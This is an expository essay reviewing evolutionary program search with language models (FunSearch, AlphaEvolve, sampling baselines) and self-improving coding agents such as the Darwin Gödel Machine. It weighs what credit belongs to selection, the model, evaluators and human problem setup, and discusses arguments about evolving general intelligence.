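Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) was the first well-known system of this kind. The user writes a program to solve a problem but leaves one short function to be evolved, such as a rule for choosing the next point to add to a set. A language model writes new versions of that function, using earlier high-scoring versions as examples, and FunSearch runs each one and stores it with its score. The stored programs are divided into "islands", populations that evolve separately, and FunSearch periodically restarts the worst islands with programs from the better ones. Its best-known result was a cap set, which is a set of points, no three in a line, in a grid with three positions along each axis. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the largest previously known had 496.

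Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe its successor. The user supplies an evaluator and a starting program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that may change. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

1. It draws a parent and several other programs from its database.
2. It puts them into a prompt, along with their scores and any instructions or background from the user.
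3. A language model replies with changes to the parent's code.
4. AlphaEvolve makes the changes and runs the evaluator on the new program.
5. It stores the new program and its scores in the database.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One function of 10 to 20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programs written in a search | Millions | Thousands |
| Time for one test | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
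| Contents of the prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, test results and background |
| Effect of a larger language model | No benefit | Better results |

Both systems evolve programs even when the user wants some other object. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains why, using the problem of connecting 50 points with as many links as possible without creating loops of three or four links. An ordinary search adds and removes links one at a time and often gets stuck on an irregular network that no single change improves. The best network is highly regular, so a short program can build it, while most of the irregular ones have no short program. Searching among programs therefore avoids many of these irregular networks. This advantage comes from representing networks as programs, not from selection.

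Georgiev and colleagues mostly used a "search mode", in which each evolved program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to search for an improvement on the best object found so far. The program's score is the quality of what it finds. One slow call to the language model can then produce a program that runs millions of fast trials. Programs that explore widely tend to score well early in the run, while those that make fine adjustments tend to do better later. Both the programs and the best object are passed on, so a poor program can still start from the results of a good one.

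### The records

Multiplying two 4×4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method twice, first to blocks and then within them, reduces the 4×4 case to 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 for matrices of complex numbers, which Novikov and colleagues call the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in this setting in 56 years.

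The claim depends on the setting, because a method that Shmuel Winograd published in 1968 also needs only 48. It uses the identity

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

Each of the 16 entries in the answer then needs two new products, which makes 32. The terms to subtract add only 16 more, for a total of 48, because all the entries in a row or column share them. But the identity works only if a₂b₂ equals b₂a₂, which is true of numbers and usually false of matrices. Strassen's method and AlphaEvolve's don't need this condition, so they still work when each entry is a block of a larger matrix. For matrices with 4,096 rows, using AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method at all six levels takes about 12 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

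DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor had reached 47 multiplications in 2022, but only for arithmetic modulo 2. About a month after AlphaEvolve's announcement, the mathematicians Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a method that matches AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications without using complex numbers. Their method is more useful because most matrices in practice contain real numbers.

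AlphaEvolve's other famous record concerns the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The answer is 6 for circles in the plane and 12 for spheres in ordinary space. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593. A computer can easily check that none of them overlap, because 593 spheres form only 175,528 pairs.

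Each result beat the best that people had published by one, the smallest possible margin, so both met the third standard when they appeared. They were also among the best results of a larger effort, in which Novikov and colleagues tried more than 50 mathematical problems, matched the best known construction on about 75 per cent and beat it on about 20 per cent.

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, extended the list to 67 problems. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution to most of them, improved on several and fell short on others. It did best when the score rose smoothly towards the answer. They concede that experts with conventional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements. But AlphaEvolve let them set up each problem in a few hours at most, without needing a specialist in every one.

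They also used AlphaEvolve to search for programs that solve a problem at every size, testing them on a range of sizes. This was harder, but it produced some of the most interesting mathematics. One construction led Tao to write a new paper. Another was for the finite field Kakeya problem, and two systems outside the evolutionary loop supplied its proof. DeepMind's reasoning system Deep Think proved that the construction works, and AlphaProof turned the argument into a proof that a computer can check.

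Some of the records were soon beaten. AlphaEvolve raised the total radius in the 26-circle packing problem from 2.634 to 2.63586, and later in 2025 ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system, reached 2.63598. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another open system that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. Since several different loops reach similar scores, the details of AlphaEvolve's loop are unlikely to explain most of its success.

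### Sampling instead of evolving

When a language model writes the candidates, the equivalent of drawing them at random is to ask it for many programs and keep the best. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tried this with two methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems.

Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve, which favours high-scoring programs as parents, with plain sampling and sequential sampling. In plain sampling, the model receives the same prompt about 2,000 times. In sequential sampling, it writes 20 programs, then 20 more with three of the first batch in the prompt, and so on for ten rounds before starting again. The three programs are chosen at random from those that ran without crashing, so a high score doesn't make a program more likely to be chosen. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem, the same family of language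 models and a prompt with little expert advice.

| Compared with ShinkaEvolve | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2 problems | 2 | 5 |
| Sequential sampling | 4 problems | 2 | 3 |

Gideoni and colleagues say that plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and sequential sampling did so on six. The table is less favourable to plain sampling, which lost more often than it won, although some of the losses were tiny, such as 0.3811 against 0.3810 on a problem where lower is better. Sequential sampling did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve overall. The comparison includes only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so a lucky or unlucky run could have changed several of these results.

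Both methods use some selection, since someone still has to pick the best program at the end. In plain sampling, this is the only selection step. Sequential sampling adds inheritance, because new programs can copy ideas from old ones, but it selects among parents only by removing programs that crash. The results suggest that inheritance helps, but they give no sign that favouring the highest scorers helps further, at least with this budget.

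Machine learning contests show the value of inheritance more clearly. Sequential sampling equalled or beat AIDE, an evolutionary system built for such contests, in six of ten contests, while plain sampling did so in only two. On ten programming problems with 50 attempts each, both kinds of sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

Novikov and colleagues had run a similar test on AlphaEvolve, comparing it with a version that always gave the language model the same initial program instead of programs from the database. That version did worse on both tasks they tried, matrix multiplication and kissing numbers. This result doesn't contradict Gideoni and colleagues, because the change removed inheritance as well as selection. A version that drew its parents from the database at random would have tested selection better.

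The kissing problem is the strongest case for a longer search. In 11 dimensions, both kinds of sampling reached only 438 spheres, far below AlphaEvolve's 593 and the previously known 592. Gideoni and colleagues note that language models tend to write down an arrangement directly rather than extend a known one, at least at first. Good solutions therefore require building on earlier work, as cumulative selection does.

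But AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, and either could explain much of the gap. With the same $20 as the samplers, ShinkaEvolve reached only 402 spheres, so favouring the fitter parents did not help it here either. The comparison shows that $20 of sampling is not enough to match AlphaEvolve, but it is still unknown whether AlphaEvolve's selection produced the 155 extra spheres.

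### Inside the runs

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined how such searches spend their time. They recorded 121 runs of four systems, including ShinkaEvolve, on six mathematical tasks and ten programming contests. The runs, of about 100 steps each, produced 10,672 programs in total.

The line of descent from the starting program to the best one had a median length of only six steps on the mathematical tasks and four on the programming contests, so most of the programs in a run contributed nothing to the best one's code. In Avida, the line leading to the first program that performed EQU had 111 changes. A language model can do much more in one step than a random mutation can, so selection has fewer steps to accumulate.

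Many steps also undid earlier ones. In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines the model added repeated lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage. This figure apparently includes comments and lines that came back with different numbers, although the main text describes the lines as identical. One program's cooling rate, a setting that controls how a search narrows, went from 0.99992 to 0.99988, returned to 0.99992 within five steps, and later disappeared and returned again. The share of repeated lines grew during 118 of the 121 runs, though some growth is expected because the stock of deleted lines also grows.

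Pelleriti and colleagues then used a language model to sort every change into one of nine types. They calculated an odds ratio for each type, which compares the odds that a change of that type raises the score with the odds for other changes. A ratio of 1 means the odds are equal.

| Type of change | Example | Odds ratio | Number of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding or removing an outside library | Bringing in a ready-made optimiser | 3.58 | 104 |
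| Efficiency | Finding the top few items without sorting the whole list | 1.61 | 464 |
| New architecture | Replacing trial and error with a formula | 1.55 | 1,075 |

The searches most often adjusted numerical constants, which isn't among the three most useful types of change, so much of their effort went to changes that were less likely to succeed. The figure for outside libraries is the least certain, because it rests on few cases and this is the only type where the language model's labels agreed poorly with a human's. If the figure is right, the most effective type of change was bringing in tools that people had already written.

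Adjusting constants doesn't need a language model. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs and tuned a handful of constants without changing the programs' structure. They used Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses earlier results to decide which values to try next. With only 24 tests per program, the tuned program equalled or beat the best program from its whole run in 13 of 15 cases. One task was to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The full run reached a score of 0.521, and tuning a program from the middle of that run gave 0.886.

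The late steps of these mathematical runs were therefore mostly replaceable, but the early steps may not have been, since they produced the programs that Pelleriti and colleagues tuned. The 0.886 case also suggests that the search may have discarded a good structure because its constants were bad. Aït Aoudia and colleagues' separate tuning step is meant to prevent this.

Pelleriti and colleagues also repeated 36 of the steps that had set a new best score, giving a language model the same prompt ten times for each step. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached 76 per cent of the original score. This does not show that breakthroughs are easy to repeat, because the prompt included the parent program. If the parent already had 76 per cent of the score, the repeats may have recovered none of the improvement.

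On the programming contests, a higher score did not always mean a better program. Pelleriti and colleagues retested 30 runs on hidden cases that were not used in selection. In nine of them, the final program beat the starting one on both the visible and the hidden cases. In another nine, it did better on the visible cases but worse on the hidden ones, so selection had favoured programs that suited the particular tests.

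### One run or forty

Researchers in this field usually run a system only once per problem because runs are expensive. Oved and colleagues measured how misleading a single run can be. They ran each of three systems forty times and used the results to calculate the best score to expect from any number of runs of any length. The table shows their results for Cloudcast, the task of sending data between cloud data centres as cheaply as possible.

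| System | Average score of one run (thousandths) | Best of forty runs (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 (first) | 1.59 (second) |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 (second) | 1.52 (third) |
| EvoX | 1.19 (third) | 1.82 (first) |

EvoX has the worst average but the best maximum, so its runs must vary widely. When only the best of forty runs counts, occasional excellent runs matter more than a good average, just as the upper tail mattered most for Altenberg's offspring. The ranking does not always change with the number of runs. On circle packing, it was the same for one run as for forty.

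Oved and colleagues also asked how best to divide a fixed budget between more runs and longer ones. Longer runs give improvements more time to accumulate, while more runs amount to sampling. With a budget of about 800 programs on PRISM, a scheduling task for computers that run language models, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 steps and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22 steps. Long runs of cumulative selection were therefore worthwhile in EvoX but hardly so in OpenEvolve, even though the task and language model were the same.

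This complicates the comparison between sampling and ShinkaEvolve. Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve one long run of 500 to 800 steps, while plain sampling drew 2,000 independent programs and sequential sampling restarted several times. The samplers may have done well partly because they had many fresh starts. ShinkaEvolve might have done better if the same $20 had been split among several shorter runs.

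### What people contributed

Gideoni and colleagues found that how people set up a problem could matter far more than the choice of search method. In one of the nine problems, the goal is to find a function that makes a certain quantity as small as possible. Earlier mathematicians had built the function from four standard polynomials with adjustable weights, and obtained 0.3523. AlphaEvolve used the same formulation and reached 0.3521, as did ShinkaEvolve and both kinds of sampling. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight polynomials and rescaled them to reduce rounding errors. After this change, all three methods they ran reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large as the one from searching the old formulation.

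Gideoni and colleagues also tried making a search space smaller. Good packings of 26 circles include some circles with a radius of about 0.13. When they allowed no radius above 0.1, every method stopped at the same total radius, 2.514. No amount of selection could have raised it, because the better packings were outside the search space.

Advice in the prompt can also make one search method look better than another. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for circle packing states the best known total, recommends particular optimisation tools and suggests putting larger circles near the centre. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a plainer prompt. The same advice made both kinds of sampling slightly worse. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote it to correct their own system's typical mistakes.

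Estimates of the human effort differ greatly. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours per problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, describes many months of work to find the constraints and scoring that led the system to valid solutions. Both could be true, because Georgiev and colleagues chose problems that mathematicians had already stated precisely, and one member of their team, Adam Zsolt Wagner, had helped to build AlphaEvolve. The experts in the other study had to work out what they wanted while they were using the system.

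People may also improve the result after the search ends. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used AlphaEvolve to evolve a method for finding good strategies in games with hidden information, such as poker. They scored each candidate by how much an ideal opponent could gain against its strategies in four small games, then tested the winner on fourteen others. Compared with the best human-designed methods, it ranked in the top three on all eighteen games and first on fifteen.

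The evolved method was complicated, so Li and colleagues removed its parts one at a time and found that three mattered. The most important was a rule that ignores the first 500 of 1,000 rounds when averaging the strategy. Without it, an ideal opponent's gain on a typical test game was about a hundred times larger. They then built a simpler method from the three parts. On the games used for selection, it let an ideal opponent gain about six times as much as the evolved method did, but on the other games it let the opponent gain about a quarter less. Selection had found three valuable ideas but had also added details that suited the four training games, and people had to separate the two.

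### Dividing the credit

Much of these systems' success comes from the trained model. On an easy problem, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed only about twice as many calls as one that cost 15 to 30 times as much per token, so it could beat the published result for a few dollars. On a harder problem, Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions, even with the same selection procedure. However, runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheaper ones, perhaps because the weaker models added variety.

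Giving the model better information also helps when selection stays the same. *AgenticEvolve* gives each population an agent that can write and run its own experiments before submitting a program. A version without these experiments, but with the same archive, populations and number of official tests, produced worse programs on both design tasks with all three language models tested.

In *The Little Scientist*, the independent researcher Smith (2026) gives the model even more of the credit. His system makes a language model follow the scientific method, with a hypothesis, a prediction and a test at every step. It wrote a DNA pattern-finding program that was more accurate than a standard tool and 11 times as fast. Smith then removed parts of the system in a series of preregistered tests. Seven of his ten versions did no better than the best of many independent attempts by the same model, and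 the full system did worse while using seven or eight times as much text. The best version showed the model only the problem, the required format and its last attempt.

Smith concludes that such systems sample, select from and recombine what training has already put into the model. His experiment supports the claim about sampling better than the claim about recombination, because he tested a reasoning procedure rather than a population of competing programs. However, each attempt in his best version could build on the last, which is a form of inheritance.

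Results on mathematical proofs are similar. Deep Think won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad without AlphaEvolve's loop, so a trained model can do difficult mathematics without evolving a population of programs. For open theorems, Gideoni and colleagues cite a 2026 study by George Tsoukalas and others, in which a very simple evolutionary loop was competitive with AlphaEvolve in experiments that cost hundreds of dollars each. This makes it less likely that elaborate selection starts to matter as soon as the budget exceeds $20.

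The human formulation determines the best score that a search can reach, and the model determines how quickly the search gets close to it. Selection uses the evaluator to pick the best of many programs. All of these systems, including plain sampling, depend on this because the model cannot reliably identify the best of its own programs. Without the evaluator, the 593-sphere arrangement would be one unverified proposal among thousands. Selection also builds improvements on one another. On ordinary problems and small budgets, this seems to take only a few steps, and choosing parents at random works about as well as choosing them by score.

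Cumulative selection may matter more on problems like the 11-dimensional kissing problem, where a good answer has to extend earlier ones. Testing this would require running AlphaEvolve on that problem many times with the same model, prompt and budget, choosing parents by score in half the runs and at random in the others. If the runs with random parents also reached 593 spheres, most of the credit for the record would go to the model, the evaluator and the people who set up the problem.

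## Could selection go on to produce general intelligence?

Evolved circuits, checkers players and packing programs each do one kind of task. The only known case of selection producing an intelligence that copes with many kinds is the human species, and some philosophers argue from that case that people could make it happen again. David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives the argument two premises. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do it, so can we before long, by which he means within centuries. Written out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

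1. Natural selection produced human intelligence.
2. Natural selection has no intelligence or foresight of its own.
3. So intelligence can arise without an intelligent maker.
4. People can set up selection too, and they can also plan ahead.
5. So people can produce human-level intelligence by selection, probably faster than nature did.

The first premise is standard biology, but an adult's abilities depend on language, schooling and tools as well as on a brain. Selection produced a brain that can learn from these things, so an artificial version would also need something to learn from.

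Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet also relied on the human case. But even if intelligence can arise without an intelligent maker, people may not be able to repeat the process. Chalmers noted that evolution may have needed something non-mechanical, a history too complicated to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. He still thought the argument was a reasonable first case for its conclusion.

The argument extends only to human-level intelligence. Chalmers adds that whoever evolved such a system could then get a better one by improving the algorithm or running it for longer. Biology gives this some support, since the birth canal limits the size of human heads and food limits the energy available to human brains. People may therefore be well short of the best that selection could produce under other conditions.

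### The selection effect

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, consider whether intelligent life evolved on Earth by luck. Suppose that it arises either on one suitable planet in ten or on only one in a trillion. In both cases, everyone who asks how often it arises lives on a planet where it did, so it seems we can't infer from our own existence which is true. Philosophers call this bias an observation-selection effect. An engineer who copied nature's method would need about ten planet-sized runs on average in the first case and a trillion in the second.

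Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is neutral evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. If the universe is large enough to contain some observers either way, this rule gives no reason to prefer the first hypothesis. The self-indication assumption gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist. On the first hypothesis, a hundred billion times as many planets would have intelligent life, so this rule favours it by that factor. Many philosophers distrust the rule because it supports such a strong conclusion about the universe without any astronomical evidence.

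Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar abilities, provides evidence that doesn't depend on choosing between these rules. Crows make tools, and octopuses solve puzzles even though their last common ancestor with people lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a small worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Our existence required only one lineage to become intelligent, so we could easily have found ourselves on a planet where no other animal had come close. The existence of several intelligent lineages suggests that evolution can turn a simple nervous system into one like a crow's or an octopus's without extraordinary luck.

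This answers only part of the objection. Crows, octopuses and people all inherited neurons and complex cells from the same ancestors, and those earlier steps may have been very unlikely. Designers can skip some of them by starting from simulated neurons or working programs. A more serious problem is that no other lineage developed human language, science or technology, so the last steps may have been unlikely even if the steps from neurons to intelligence like a crow's were not.

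Shulman and Bostrom also consider the timing of evolution, using a calculation that goes back to the physicist Brandon Carter. If someone has one hour to open two locks by guessing, and the first takes 10 hours on average and the second 1,000, she will nearly always fail. In the rare cases when she succeeds, each lock takes about 20 minutes on average, even though one is a hundred times harder, and about 20 minutes remain. In general, n very unlikely steps that all happen within a time T divide it into n + 1 gaps that average T/(n + 1), however unlikely each step was.

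Earth has been habitable for roughly four billion years and may stay so for another billion. If that last billion is typical of the gaps between very unlikely steps in the evolution of intelligence, there were about four such steps. Nervous systems are about 600 million years old, less than one typical gap, so several of these steps probably didn't happen in that time, though one easily could have. This estimate is based on a single planet.

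### The cost of repeating evolution

Even without bad luck, repeating evolution might take too much computing. Ajeya Cotra (2020), then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much it would take in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. Her "evolution anchor" adds up all the computing that animals' nervous systems have done since the first neurons. She assumed that the average animal resembled a nematode, a tiny worm with a few hundred neurons.

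| Quantity | Rough estimate |
|---|---|
| Animals alive at any time | 10^21 |
| Operations per second in each nervous system | 10^4 |
| Seconds since the first neurons | 10^16 |
| Total operations | 10^41 |

The largest published estimate of the computation used to train a single AI model is about 5 × 10^26 operations, Epoch AI's figure for xAI's Grok 4. The evolution anchor is 200 trillion times larger. If the largest training run quadrupled in size every year, it would reach the evolution anchor in about 24 years.

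There are good reasons to think 10^41 is too high. Natural selection used most of that computation on worms and insects that it was not selecting for intelligence, whereas a designer can reward intelligence from the start. The designer can also use better-informed variation than random mutation, and gradient learning can get far more information from each test than selection's limit of about one bit per offspring. Today's language models have gained considerable general ability with 10^26 operations, although they learned from text that evolved intelligences had already written. Cotra gave the evolution anchor only 10 per cent of the weight in her forecast.

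The figure could also be too low. It counts the operations needed to run the animals' nervous systems but not those needed to simulate their bodies or the world around them. It leaves out about three billion years of evolution before neurons. A realistic simulation of a worm's neurons might need far more than 10,000 operations per second. The selection effect could also make the figure too low. If only one planet in a million gets from the first neurons to human intelligence, the expected number of operations needed to copy nature is 10^47 instead of 10^41.

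### Why artificial worlds stop producing new things

The estimate assumes that a simulated world would keep producing new abilities for as long as it ran. Researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike processes in computers, have tried to build such worlds. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of open-endedness to this field's aim of reproducing the unbounded novelty of biological evolution.

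The best-known attempt is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. He wrote one program of 80 instructions that copied itself, and let its descendants mutate and compete for memory and processor time. Programs that copied themselves more successfully became more common, without any fitness score. Parasites of 45 instructions soon evolved. They had lost their own copying code and used their neighbours'. Some programs then evolved resistance to the parasites, and others evolved to take over the parasites' processor time. One lineage shrank to 22 instructions and could still copy itself without help.

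After an early burst of new ways of life, none of which Ray had designed, Tierra mostly produced variations on the same few. This was probably because its environment offered programs so little to do. They could succeed only by copying themselves, short programs copy faster than long ones, and the only things to exploit were other programs. Tierra had not run out of possible programs, since its programs had unlimited heredity. Avida's programs similarly have little left to do once they perform all nine logic functions. Ray later spread Tierra over a network of computers to make its world more varied, but did not get the explosion of complexity he had hoped for.

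Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a definition that separates endless novelty from mere change. An observer watches a system produce a series of things, such as programs or designs. After seeing the first t of them, the observer tries to predict a later one, number T, and makes an average error of ℓ(t, T). The system is open-ended for that observer if its products are

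- novel, meaning that for any t and T there is a still later product T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T), and
- learnable, meaning that ℓ(t, T) falls as t increases, for any T.

A clock fails the first condition because an observer who has watched it for a day can predict it equally well forever. A series of coin tosses fails the second because, although it is unpredictable, watching more tosses doesn't help anyone predict the next. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended for human players because its moves surprised experts, who could then learn from them. A system can therefore be open-ended within one narrow game and still lack general intelligence. The definition also refers to an unlimited future, so no finite experiment can show that a system meets it.

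### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A more recent approach is to evolve programs that write programs, in the hope that each improvement will help produce the next. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible for real systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

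The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model, whose weights come from training, and a scaffold, the surrounding code that contains its prompts, tools, memory and working procedure. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the field according to which of these parts changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes only the scaffold.

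It begins with one simple agent, which has tools for running commands and editing files. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. Any agent can be picked, but the system favours those that score well and have few offspring. The parent studies the records of its own failures, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

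After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, compared with 20.0 per cent for the first agent. On all of Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose by 16.5 points, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used for selection, it rose by 24 points, from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent. The gain was probably larger on those 50 tasks because selection favoured agents that suited them or were lucky on them.

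Zhang and colleagues tested two simpler versions of the system. In one, the original agent wrote every new version, so improvements to the agents could not improve the editing. It improved early but soon slowed down. The other had no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so one bad change made later progress harder. Both finished with lower scores than the full system on both benchmarks. The line leading to the best SWE-bench agent included two agents that scored worse than their parents, much as a harmful change preceded EQU in Avida.

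Many of the improvements were ordinary good practice, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts and choosing the best. The improvements also worked with language models that weren't used in the run.

| Language model | First agent on SWE-bench | Evolved agent on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), used in the run | 20.0% | 50.0% |
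| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The same evolved code added 10 points with one model and 40 with another. With the crude first scaffold, all three models performed about equally badly. The better scaffold apparently let the stronger models use abilities they already had. Selection produced that scaffold, but it did not make the models themselves more capable, because their weights were frozen throughout. The rules for choosing parents and testing offspring were fixed too. The experiment could improve how a model wrote variants only by changing the instructions and tools around it.

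SWE-bench Verified is also much less trusted now than it was then. Zhang and colleagues already thought that language models had probably seen its tasks in training, and in February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit that found models had seen some of them. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of these, or about a sixth of the full set of 500, had tests that rejected correct solutions. These faults affect the first agent as well as the evolved one, so they don't account for the whole rise from 20 to 50 per cent. But some of the rise could reflect better recall of known repairs, or better guesses about what a faulty test checks for.

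### Choosing parents by their descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, questioned an assumption behind this system, that agents which solve more programming tasks are also better at producing improved agents. They compared each agent's selection score with the best score among its descendants. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was only 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot.

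They therefore judge an agent by its whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants:

estimated value = tests passed by the clade ÷ tests taken by the clade

Suppose one agent passes 6 of 10 tests and its offspring pass 8 of 40, while another passes 4 of 10 and its offspring pass 24 of 40. The first agent has the higher score, but the system usually prefers the second because it and its offspring together pass 56 per cent of their tests, compared with 28 per cent for the first and its offspring. Dairy farmers similarly judge a bull by his daughters' milk. On SWE-bench, this combined pass rate had a correlation of 0.78 with later success when Wang and colleagues gave more weight to estimates based on more tests, and 0.51 when they weighted all estimates equally.

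The effect on the final agents is less certain. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the new method raised the number solved from 24 to 34, and the Darwin Gödel Machine raised it to 32. A difference of two tasks could easily be chance, although the new method also used less than half the computing time. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, the score rose from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark not used in selection, the evolved agent scored 40.1 per cent, up from 34.8. SWE-agent, a leading scaffold designed by people, solved one task fewer with the same language model, so selection roughly equalled the best human work in designing scaffolds.

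### Sharing between lineages

In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) let two parent agents at a time see each other's code changes and test records. This works somewhat like crossover, since a useful tool from one line of descent can enter another. The best agent drew on 17 earlier agents, compared with nine in a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that they ran as a baseline.

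Some of their reported rise on SWE-bench, from 20.0 to 71.0 per cent, came from a better language model. After 20 of the 30 iterations, they replaced Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote and tested the agents, with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison system switched models at the corresponding point, produced the same number of agents and reached 56.7 per cent, so the 14-point lead over it is better evidence that sharing helped.

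*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar comparisons but changes only the scaffold, not the model. Besides studying single failures, its agents compare two of their own attempts at different tasks, or compare their attempt with one by an agent from another lineage. If an agent fails two tasks for the same reason, the fault must lie in something that both tasks need, which leaves fewer places to look. Liu, Liu and colleagues report that this method raised a fairly small language model's score on Polyglot from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent. Their method also wins in simulations, but they chose how much more often comparisons led to a correct repair there, so only the benchmarks can show whether that advantage exists.

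### Improving the improver

In all these systems, people wrote the instructions an agent follows to look for improvements. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made these instructions part of the code that an agent can rewrite. Each "hyperagent" contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies both the task agent and itself. The tests and the method for choosing parents stayed fixed in the main experiments.

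In one set of runs, hyperagents learned to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers and to design rewards for training a simulated robot. On new papers, the typical accuracy of the best agents rose from 0 to 71 per cent. The first agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so the starting figure exaggerates the gain. An existing reviewing program designed by people scored 63 per cent.

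The more interesting experiment tested whether the agents had become better at making improvements. Zhang and colleagues gave meta agents from those runs the new task of producing programs that grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. For 50 iterations, the meta agents could change the grading programs but not themselves.

| What came from the earlier runs | Typical gain in grading accuracy after 50 iterations |
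|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| The task agent only | 10 points |
| The meta agent only | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

The meta agents had added features such as a record of past scores and a memory of which changes had worked. These helped with a task that had played no part in their evolution, so selection had improved the variation operator in a fairly general way. This is the kind of change that an accelerating process would need. (The wrong-format problem affected this task too, so part of the 62 points again came from learning how to answer.)

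But the advantage did not last. When Zhang and colleagues let the hyperagents keep modifying themselves for 200 iterations on the grading task, those with a head start reached 64 per cent and those without one reached 61 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier improvements sped up progress at first but did not clearly raise the final score. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

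### Do the gains continue?

These systems started from different agents and used different language models, so their scores can't be used to rank them. The last column shows how much room the benchmark leaves for further improvement.

| System | Benchmark | First agent | Best agent | Points left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% | 69.3 |
| Hyperagents | Polyglot | 8.4% | 26.7% | 73.3 |
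| Huxley-Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Verified | 53.2% | 61.4% | 38.6 |
| Group-Evolving Agents | SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 71.0% (model upgraded) | 29.0 |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 50.8% | 93.3% | 6.7 |

The evidence so far points more to levelling off than to acceleration, but it is thin. The grading experiment shows levelling off most clearly. It is unknown whether the Darwin Gödel Machine would have kept improving in a longer run, since 80 iterations already took about two weeks. Weng and colleagues put the cost of one SWE-bench run at about $13,000. The Mendel Gödel Machine's scaffold already scores close to the maximum on its benchmark, so even large further improvements would barely change its score.

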